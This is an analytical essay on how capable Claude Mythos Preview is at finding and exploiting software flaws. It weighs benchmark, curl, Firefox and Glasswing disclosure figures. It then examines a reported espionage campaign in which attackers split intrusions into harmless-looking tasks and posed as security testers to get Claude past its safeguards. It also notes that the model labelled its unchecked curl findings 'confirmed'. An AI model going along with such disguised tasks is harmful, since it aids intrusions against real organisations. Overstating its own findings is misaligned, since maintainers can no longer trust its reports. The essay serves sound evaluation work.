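Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, almost four months before it published the attack on HAWK. The company thought the model was too good at hacking to release publicly, so it set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers early access so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "in every major operating system and every major web browser". It also reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

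### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses it. An attacker needs both, but many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit, because modern software has several layers of protection and a flaw may only crash the program. Defenders mostly need to find the flaws, though a working exploit is good proof that a flaw is real.

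Anthropic claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws, but the gain it measured was much larger for exploits. In one test it ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many. In another test the models had to build exploits for known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, about 90 times as often.

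In *Mythos*, the security company Semgrep also said the biggest jump was in exploits. But much of the public argument was about finding flaws, probably because outsiders could test that part without access to the model.

### Could cheaper models find the same flaws?

More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic said it had found were still unpatched, so the company could describe only a few. Two of these became test cases. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let a stranger crash a machine over the network. The other, in the related system FreeBSD, was 17 years old and could give an attacker complete control of certain servers.

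AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, showed the relevant code to eight cheap models, some of them very small. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw. Only one fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, and another labelled that code "robust".

Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, helped the models a lot by giving them the single function that contained the flaw, sometimes with a hint about what to consider, whereas Mythos Preview had started from a whole project. He acknowledges that his results are an upper limit on what these models would achieve if they had to search for flaws themselves.

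A model that calls all code faulty would also pass this test. After a reader pointed this out, Fort repeated the FreeBSD test with seven of the models, adding the patched version of the code. The models reported a flaw in all 20 runs on the faulty code, but also in 13 of the 19 runs on the patched code. They were only about 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw in the faulty code as in the patched code, so a report was very weak evidence of a flaw. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, got every run right.

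Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder test. Semgrep gave five models the whole file that contained each flaw and ran each model eight times per file. None of the 80 runs gave a fully correct answer, and only three named the right function as the main problem and gave a partly correct explanation. The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the function with the flaw.

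Another security company then got a different result with two of the same models. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model divided the file into chunks, and a separate copy of the model examined each one. Opus 4.6 found both flaws this way in all three runs. GPT-5.4 found only the FreeBSD flaw, and neither model fully reproduced two other flaws from Anthropic's announcement, in the programs FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

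| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | One function, sometimes with a hint | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models fully |
| Semgrep | One function | All 24 runs of the three leading closed models, though not in full detail | 4 of 40 runs fully, one of which still called the code safe |
| Semgrep | The whole file | 0 of 40 runs | 0 of 40 runs |
| Vidoc Security | The whole file, which the model split up | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs, all by Opus 4.6 |

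So an older public model could find both of Anthropic's best-known examples if somebody pointed it at the right file and organised the search well. Choosing the file is a real part of the work, but Anthropic also organised its search by having the model rank a project's files and examine the most promising ones first.

None of these tests compared other models with Mythos Preview on equal terms. Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw in a set of about a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues say that number only makes sense in hindsight. Semgrep ran each model only eight times. A model that found a flaw in one run out of ten would still have a 43% chance of missing it in all eight. A fair test would give every model the same budget and a whole project to search, and would count false alarms. Vidoc Security doesn't say how many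 false alarms came from the other chunks.

### One flaw in curl

The best-known sceptical result came from curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, signed up for access to Mythos Preview but never received it. Someone else with access used the model to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report on 6 May. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes his team's assessment of the report.

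The report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours' checking, the curl team accepted one and rated it low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and three were false positives describing behaviour that curl's documentation already explains. Stenberg was amused that the model had labelled its own findings confirmed. He had expected a long list, and concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

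He also gave reasons not to read too much into this result, which came from a single project. Other AI tools had scanned curl over the previous eight to ten months and prompted 200 to 300 fixes, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview scanned the code after those fixes, when fewer easy flaws were left to find. The report also described about twenty bugs that were not vulnerabilities, and almost none of them were false positives.

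Epoch AI later wrote in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model had found one vulnerability "alongside four false positives". Those four include the ordinary bug, which was a real defect. Epoch AI also inferred that earlier tools had apparently found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found, but one scan can't establish that, because a second might have found more.

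Curl certainly had more vulnerabilities than Mythos Preview found. AISLE reports that Stenberg's post led to a rush of research on curl and then to a release with 18 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), the most for any curl release. AISLE had found six of the 18, including the oldest issue ever reported in the program, so at least that one must have been in the code that Mythos Preview scanned. Comparing a single scan with the work of many researchers using many tools is a little unfair, but the result does weaken the defence that curl had too few vulnerabilities left to find.

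### 271 flaws in Firefox

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had the opposite experience. *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 148 had fixed 22 found by Opus 4.6. Mozilla's engineers, who have years of experience with the work of leading security researchers, judged the model "every bit as capable" as those researchers. They had not seen it find anything that an elite human could not have found.

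The increase from 22 to 271 is about twelvefold, but it doesn't isolate the difference between the two models because the method also changed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the 22 fixes came from an earlier collaboration with Anthropic. Mozilla then built its own harness, which runs many copies of a model to test suspected bugs in the running browser and discards any they cannot reproduce. Mozilla first used this harness with Opus 4.6, which also found an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities. Mozilla credits both the better harness and the better model, but doesn't report how many vulnerabilities each model found with the same harness and effort.

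According to Mozilla's figures, Mythos Preview found most of the security bugs fixed in April. Mozilla fixed 423 that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of them, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 by other routes. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models and a third from older techniques. So other models found about 37, but Mozilla doesn't say how much it used them.

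Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw. Mozilla usually assigns the rating from the kind of crash, without trying to build an exploit, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone has a working attack. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a walled-off process, so an attacker normally has to combine several flaws to take over the browser.

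Differences between the two projects help explain why their results seem to conflict. Firefox is a much larger program than curl, and curl had already had months of fixes from AI scanners. Stenberg expected that any project that had not used such tools would find a huge number of flaws with Mythos Preview or many of its competitors. According to his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the flood of good AI-assisted reports to curl began in about March 2026, before Anthropic had announced the model.

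### Two new tests of exploits

The evidence on exploits is stronger. When Anthropic launched the model, the existing public tests were too easy to measure its ability. Two harder tests appeared within weeks, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model gets the faulty version and the patch, and has to turn the flaw into an attack while V8's own sandbox is switched on. A program scores the attack on 16 abilities, up to running any code the attacker wants. Mythos Preview reached that top level on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model reached it, on two flaws, and it was running in its own proprietary software instead of the harness used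 for Mythos Preview.

ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws, but it leaves the standard protections off. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview built a working exploit for 157 and Opus 4.6 for 15. These counts exclude cases where the model exploited a different flaw from the one it was given.

Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, though ExploitBench's developers checked the results and transcripts. One of them, Seunghyun Lee, examined how the model had attacked one flaw. He had discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly". Few people could have recognised that the approach was unpublished and hard.

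### Attacks on networks without defenders

In a real attack, an intruder needs more than an exploit for one program and has to move through a network from machine to machine. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can do this on simulated networks. Its results also matter because it ran the tests itself and doesn't sell security software.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports on two tests. In the first, capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second test was an attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a complete takeover involves 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first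 model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The network had no active defenders or common defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, and said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

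OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did almost as well. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it finished the simulation in two of ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that it averaged around 22 steps with the largest computing budget. Many people took this to mean that Mythos Preview wasn't special.

AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it succeeded in six of ten attempts, and that GPT-5.5 had three successes by then. With so few attempts, two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulation, an attack on industrial equipment, which it did in three of ten attempts.

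### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI published its review of the public evidence on 11 June. For exploits, it combined about fifteen sets of test results into one index. Such an index estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best reproduce the published scores. This allows comparisons between models evaluated on different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

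It also helps with tests that have become too easy. Suppose a model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where a is its ability and d is the test's difficulty. On a test of difficulty 0, models with abilities 4 and 5 score 98% and 99%, so they are hard to tell apart. On a test of difficulty 5, they score 27% and 50%. Many of the early comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 used tests like the easy one, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym are more like the hard one.

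Epoch AI drew a trend line through the best models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of it, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, meaning that a model this good would have arrived about seven months later at the usual pace. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The intervals overlap slightly, so the index suggests that Mythos Preview was further ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

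Part of the earlier confusion arose because Anthropic let people test two versions of the model, both called "Mythos Preview". One was from partway through development, and the other was the stronger version that Project Glasswing's members received in April. The earlier version was close to GPT-5.5, and people who said this were right about the version they had results for.

The index has its own weaknesses. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks, and a test of financial software that Anthropic helped to develop. Anthropic ran the model on all of these except AISI's networks. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest possible score on some tests. For ExploitGym, for example, it assumed that 65% of the flaws could be exploited, though it found that any figure of 50% or more gave similar results.

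Epoch AI had no comparable set of tests for finding flaws, so it looked at how many high and critical vulnerabilities 21 large organisations had published. In May 2026 the number was 262% above the 2025 level, or about 3.6 times as many. But much more searching was also going on, which could explain the increase even if the model was no better at finding flaws. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a programme of its own. If a model finds one serious flaw in every hundred runs, a company that goes from 1,000 runs to 10,000 will find 100 flaws instead of ten.

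The closest thing to a controlled comparison was another Anthropic test, in which models look for flaws in open-source programs and try to exploit them. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash 76.7% of the time, a real but modest lead over the 61.5% scored by Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, and that its practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. The second conclusion seems to me a correct reading of the scores, but it rests on less evidence, mainly reports from companies that had free access to the model.

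### The sceptics and their interests

Bruce Schneier was probably the most prominent sceptic, but he did not dismiss the model. He called it both real and marketing in the title of an interview carried in Schneier on Security's *Bruce Schneier, Claude Mythos* (2026). In an essay for The Guardian on 8 May, he argued that it was about as powerful as other systems but still had frightening implications for hacking. He had also called Mozilla's 271 flaws "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

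Fort and Stenberg mainly argued that Anthropic had exaggerated its lead. They have a good case on finding flaws. AISLE had used various models since mid-2025 to find more than 180 vulnerabilities that outsiders then confirmed, including 15 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. But neither Stenberg's work on curl nor AISLE's experiment tested the bigger claim, which was about exploiting flaws. Stenberg's team was looking for flaws to fix and had no reason to build attacks. Fort asked his models to describe how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and some gave plausible answers, but he did not have them write an exploit and run it. He accepts that doing so may still need a leading model.

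Several participants in this argument had products to sell. AISLE concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model, and it sells such a system. Schneier reportedly advises AISLE and has cited its experiment in support of his view. Semgrep and Vidoc Security also sell tools for finding flaws, and Anthropic sells the model. These interests don't make their results wrong, and AISLE published its full transcripts, so readers could see the hints in its prompts. On conflicts of interest, Stenberg is the easiest critic to trust, because he was judging reports about his own program and had no rival scanner to promote.

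### After similar models went on sale

On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at this level would be widely available in six to 12 months. Anthropic released one on 9 June, when it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use with added safeguards and Mythos 5 for selected defenders (Clyde & Co, *AI-powered cyber threats*, 2026). Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

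The release of Fable 5 was an imperfect test of Anthropic's original fear. Fable 5 had built-in safety filters that Mythos 5 lacked, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and Mythos 5 was still available by invitation only in August. If Fable 5 had caused little harm, the filters might have been the reason.

Wider access allowed more direct comparisons, and Mythos did poorly in some of them. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested 17 set-ups on a common kind of web flaw, which lets one user see another's data by changing an identifier. People had already confirmed 144 such flaws in the test code. Mythos, whose version Semgrep doesn't specify, found 20 of them, or 13.9%, and came 15th. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 38.2%. Of the flaws Mythos reported, 80% were real, the fifth-best result.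 Labs would call that 80% its true-positive rate, but in statistics the term means the share of real flaws found, which was 13.9%.

This doesn't mean that Mythos was worse than 14 other models at finding flaws in general, because Semgrep could run it only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and judged its answers by a different method from the others. Results also depended heavily on the harness, the software surrounding the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best harness as in its worst, a bigger gap than any between two models in the test. Semgrep sells one of those harnesses, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, but Mozilla, which had no harness to sell, had reached a similar view.

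In September the consulting firm Booz Allen published a ranking that filled one of the gaps in AISI's tests. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that half of the score depended on how far a model could get into a defended network, and that the firm counted only what it could confirm in the network's own logs. Mythos scored 80 when the models worked without supporting software, but the ranking no longer held once some cheap software was added.

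Stenberg's team kept using Anthropic's models despite his verdict on the marketing. At the end of October curl joined a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects and tells the developers what it finds. According to Stenberg, the first automated message arrived early on 5 November.

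## Counting the vulnerabilities in Project Glasswing

Anthropic's message to curl had the subject line "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". Hundreds of other open-source projects had also received reports from Anthropic. By 2 November 2026, its models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, and maintainers had patched 629. Anthropic, its critics and the press have quoted many figures between those two, often without making clear what they were counting.

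### From 23,019 candidates to 1,094 serious flaws

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the first detailed figures on 22 May. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model produces, before anybody has checked it. The model rated 6,202 of the candidates as high or critical in severity.

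Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 findings. Six outside security firms engaged by Anthropic did nearly all of this work, and the company's staff did the rest. A reviewer reproduces the problem and grades its severity again. If the problem is real, the reviewer looks for an existing fix and writes a report for the maintainers. The reviewers judged 1,587 of the checked findings (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical in severity. Nearly three in ten were therefore real but less serious than the model had estimated.

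These rates provide little evidence about the other 16,817 candidates, which the model had rated medium or low. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports 1,900 reviewed findings across all severities, so reviewers had looked at only about 150 of the lower-rated ones.

Some of the coverage misreported the numbers. Help Net Security wrote that Anthropic had pointed the model at 281 projects, but 281 is the number of projects that had received reports, according to the dashboard text quoted by Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list. TNW (2026) referred to "10,000 critical vulnerabilities" found in a month, but Anthropic had said "high- or critical-severity" and was describing what about 50 partner companies had found, mostly in their own software. Outsiders can't check the 10,000 figure, because Anthropic's public records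 cover only open-source projects.

### How Anthropic got to 3,900

Anthropic also said that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in open-source code, even if it found nothing more. The calculation multiplies all 6,202 findings by the share that reviewers had confirmed as serious:

6,202 × 1,094 ÷ 1,752 ≈ 3,873

This assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed findings resemble the 28% that people had reviewed. If the reviewers had picked findings at random, the estimate would probably be right to within about 150. But Anthropic did not say they had, and its policy is to put the most serious findings first. If the unreviewed findings held up only half as often as the reviewed ones, the total would be about 2,500.

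Later reviews provide a partial test. The table combines the May counts with those on the disclosure dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November. The dashboard covers all severities and, by November, several models.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 1,596 | 5,087 |
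| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the firms reviewed 4,476 more findings and judged 4,283 of them (95.7%) real. This rate should have fallen if the firms had reviewed the best findings first, so the result is mildly reassuring about the projection. However, newer models produced some of the later findings, and the figures don't measure how serious the flaws are.

### Real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities

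Anthropic's true-positive rate includes duplicates (bugs somebody had already reported) and "won't fix" findings, which the maintainers are unlikely to address because, for example, an attacker could hardly ever reach the faulty code. Anthropic says it has to rely on the firms' verdicts because it learns what the maintainers think only after sending them the report. It calls the rate "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though patches take longer to appear.

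The 45 reports to curl show how much the definition matters. They came through OSS Scanner, the service that curl had just joined, and no person had reviewed them first. The model had rated one finding medium and the other 44 low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives his team's verdicts:

- five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity
- 36 were "just bugs"
- three were not even bugs
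- one was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real defect, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. A lab could call either figure its true-positive rate. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high-quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Ordinary bugs accounted for 80% of these reports, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year.

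The 11% cannot be applied to all of Anthropic's findings, because the outside firms concentrate on findings rated high or critical, and these were nearly all rated low. Curl had also recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Still, the result shows that a rate of about 90% is compatible with very few security flaws, so readers need to know what the reviewers were asked to confirm. Anthropic's dashboard is inconsistent about this, describing the firms as checking for a "real bug" in one place and a "real vulnerability" in another.

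### VulnCheck's audit of the ledger

In May Anthropic also began publishing a ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from those details. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had written those details by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real.

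Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, has audited the ledger several times. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* describes his finding in June that the ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws and left out the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised at the launch. That flaw was on the list by November. His September audit, which he updated in November, was more critical.

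| Status in the ledger | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 191 | 193 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicate | 2 | 1,654 |
| Total | 2,736 | 7,349 |

By September Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, so the ledger covered about a tenth of them. Garrity (2026) argued in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger casts doubt on the claimed true-positive rate of 91.4%, because it lists more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones.

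This argument is weak. Of the 449 findings that had reached one of those outcomes, 55% were withdrawn or duplicates, but bad outcomes show up sooner because Anthropic can withdraw a finding by editing a record, while a fix may take a volunteer weeks. The 247 withdrawals and duplicates were only 9% of the ledger, so even if every one had been a false alarm, the other 91% could still have been real. Many of the 247 were probably not false alarms, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to its details produces a new hash. The comparison can't confirm the 91.4% either, because the ledger includes findings that no outside firm had reviewed.

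### How severe were they?

Garrity's evidence on severity is much stronger. Among the ledger entries that both the model and the software's maintainers rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Slow patching can't explain the difference, because both rated the same flaws.

Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers often apply and the model doesn't have. Garrity couldn't test this because the ledger omits the scores behind each rating, such as the one for whether an attacker needs an account on the machine. The maintainers' ratings usually come from published advisories, so they cover only a small part of the ledger. Maintainers seem less likely to write an advisory for a trivial flaw, and if so, the gap may be wider among the flaws they haven't rated.

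The gap could lower the projection. At the firms' rate, about 5,620 of the 6,202 findings would be real. If maintainers confirmed about 56% of the serious flaws the model claimed, at most about 3,150 would be high or critical, instead of nearly 3,900.

The dashboard's figures are more flattering, with the model and the outside firms giving the same severity rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. Of the 1,430 findings that the model rated high or critical, the firms confirmed 1,373 (96%) as high or critical. In May, they had confirmed only 69% of those that were real. The model may have improved, but the dashboard's comparison also leaves out reviewed findings that aren't in the ledger. Anthropic reports the most serious findings first, so those that reviewers downgraded are less likely to be in the ledger.

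Some of the flaws were serious. One in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces 442 CVEs to Anthropic and reports that attackers are known to have exploited only two of them. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers, but it is weak evidence because the number would also be low if defenders had fixed dangerous flaws in time.

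### Duplicates and missing fixes

By November the number of duplicates in the ledger had jumped from two to 1,654. Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If somebody else already knew about the bug, the entry goes under "withdrawn". VulnCheck had warned in September that other people would find and fix the same flaws first if Anthropic was slow to report them. It presented the jump as confirmation, but duplicates among Anthropic's own findings don't show that anyone else found the flaws. Garrity had found some evidence for the warning in 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them.

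The duplicates are still embarrassing for Anthropic, which had sent many of them to maintainers as separate flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites Anthropic's October statement that it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. The November dashboard shows 3,225, and Anthropic says it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The drop of roughly 1,700 is close to the number of duplicates, so most of the duplicates were probably among the unreviewed reports. If so, they have little effect on the 94.2% rate, which covers only reviewed findings.

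VulnCheck's claim that maintainers fixed just 15 more flaws between September and November is probably wrong too. It is based on the ledger, where the fixed entries rose from 202 to 217. Over the same period, the number of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Garrity had noticed in September that the two totals didn't match, and that Anthropic's separate lists of advisories also disagreed with the main ledger. He suspected that AI had helped to compile the ledger and that nobody had reviewed it properly. Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes the details, so a delay in marking flaws as fixed in the ledger may explain part of the gap, but a reader can't confirm this from the published records. The ledger isn't much use for checking the dashboard's figures when the two differ by a factor of three.

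VulnCheck's other headline figure, that maintainers have fixed under 1% of the findings, has the wrong denominator. Maintainers had no chance to fix most of the 37,966 candidates because those candidates have never reached them. The 629 patches are 1.7% of the candidates but 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported. Poireault asked Anthropic about VulnCheck's November audit and had received no answer when his article appeared.

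### Why so few patches?

Schneier found the small number of patches suspicious. On 8 June he wrote that there was "something fishy about the data that I don't understand". In the same post he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A reader named Chris Drake replied that Schneier couldn't say that without the data he complained was missing.

In May, Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were still within the 90 days the industry normally allows for a fix. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason was a good one at the time, but it no longer applies to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, because their 90 days had all passed by the end of August. Even if every patch counted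 by November fixed one of those flaws, the counted patches would cover only 39% of them, though the share would be higher if many of the early reports were duplicates.

Checking the findings is also slow. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Between May and November, Anthropic's models added 14,947 candidates, more than three times as many as the outside firms reviewed.

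Anthropic has responded with money and a service called OSS Scanner. In August it put $35 million of credits into a fund that will pay for patching and automating such work, TNW reported. OSS Scanner gets findings to maintainers sooner by leaving the checking to them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Curl's team worked through its 45 reports in under two weeks, but eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on 18 November. Stenberg complained that the reports were far too long and wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

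## Anthropic's 2025 report of a largely autonomous spying campaign

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model for espionage. Curl's developers could compare Anthropic's bug reports with their own code, but outsiders had nothing similar to examine here because the evidence was in Anthropic's private logs.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked roughly 30 organisations with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs by itself. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic said Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale mostly without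 human intervention.

The attackers built a program that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the attackers pretended to be security firms testing defences. Claude searched for weaknesses, collected passwords, sorted stolen data and wrote up the results. People chose the targets and approved the major steps.

The campaign was an extreme case, so the percentage is not evidence about ordinary misuse. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called the campaign the most autonomous misuse the team had seen. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

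### 80 to 90% of what?

Anthropic has described the figure in several ways, which could be very different quantities. In the full report, it is a share of "all tactical work", and in Anthropic's summary post with the same title, it is a share of "the campaign". Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave two more versions at a congressional hearing in December, recorded in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He spoke of "the work that previously required humans to do", while his written statement refers to the campaign's tasks.

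Anthropic says it based the figure on the campaign's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it did not publish a calculation. Readers can roughly check the figure against the report's two worked examples, a break-in and the theft of a database, which list the steps and times for Claude and for the human operator.

| What is counted | Claude's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 88% and 82% | 14 of 16 steps in the break-in, 9 of 11 in the theft |
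| Working time | 86% to 99% | 1 to 6 hours for Claude, 2 to 20 minutes for the operator |
| Decisions to go ahead | None | A person approved the break-in and the final choice of data to steal |

The published figure best fits a count of steps. But Anthropic could have divided the steps differently, and it doesn't say whether the examples were typical.

None of these counts includes the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein says that people built it and that it was the hardest part of the system. If all 30 targets had taken the longest times in both examples, Claude would have worked for 300 hours and the operators for 15, giving Claude 95% of the total hours. If one programmer had also spent eight 40-hour weeks on the framework, Claude's share would fall to 47%. Nobody outside the group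 knows how long the framework took to build, and the attackers could reuse it, which would raise Claude's share with each new campaign.

Klein also estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. That figure is probably more useful to defenders than the percentage, because it describes how much more one operator could do. But Graham called the estimate preliminary, and Anthropic hasn't explained its method.

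### Speed and office hours

Anthropic treated the speed of the requests as proof that the attackers were not just asking Claude for advice. In its summary post, the company first claimed "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in all, "often multiple per second". Even the corrected rate rules out a person typing each request. But ordinary scanning software also works faster than people, so the speed is evidence of automation but doesn't show how much judgement the model supplied.

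Lee still repeated the withdrawn figure after the December hearing, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*. He is chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. He also wrote of "30 US targets", although Graham's statement described the targets as foreign governments and global companies.

Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. Anthropic used these hours as evidence that the operators were in China, but they also suggest that the operation depended on people, since a system that needed none could have worked all night. This fits Klein's description, in which Claude finished one stage and waited for a person to review the results before starting the next. He said the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

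### Why defenders expected indicators

An indicator of compromise is a technical trace of an attack, such as a file hash or server address, that others can use to look for the attack. If a report lists a server the attackers used, a hospital's security team can search its own records for connections to that server. A match may reveal a break-in that nobody had noticed. Other security companies can also use the indicators to check the report's account independently.

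Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. Such reports normally include domain names, file hashes, details of phishing emails and the attackers' tools, according to djnn, an offensive security specialist quoted by The Stack. Many also classify the attackers' methods using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Anthropic did not name the open-source tools Claude had used.

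The Stack contrasts this with a report that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier about another group with suspected links to China. That report did include indicators, which readers could use to look for the attack. Volexity was also highly confident that the group was using language models, but it had to infer this from indirect evidence, such as nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of the campaigns. Anthropic had direct records of the AI but published neither the records nor the indicators.

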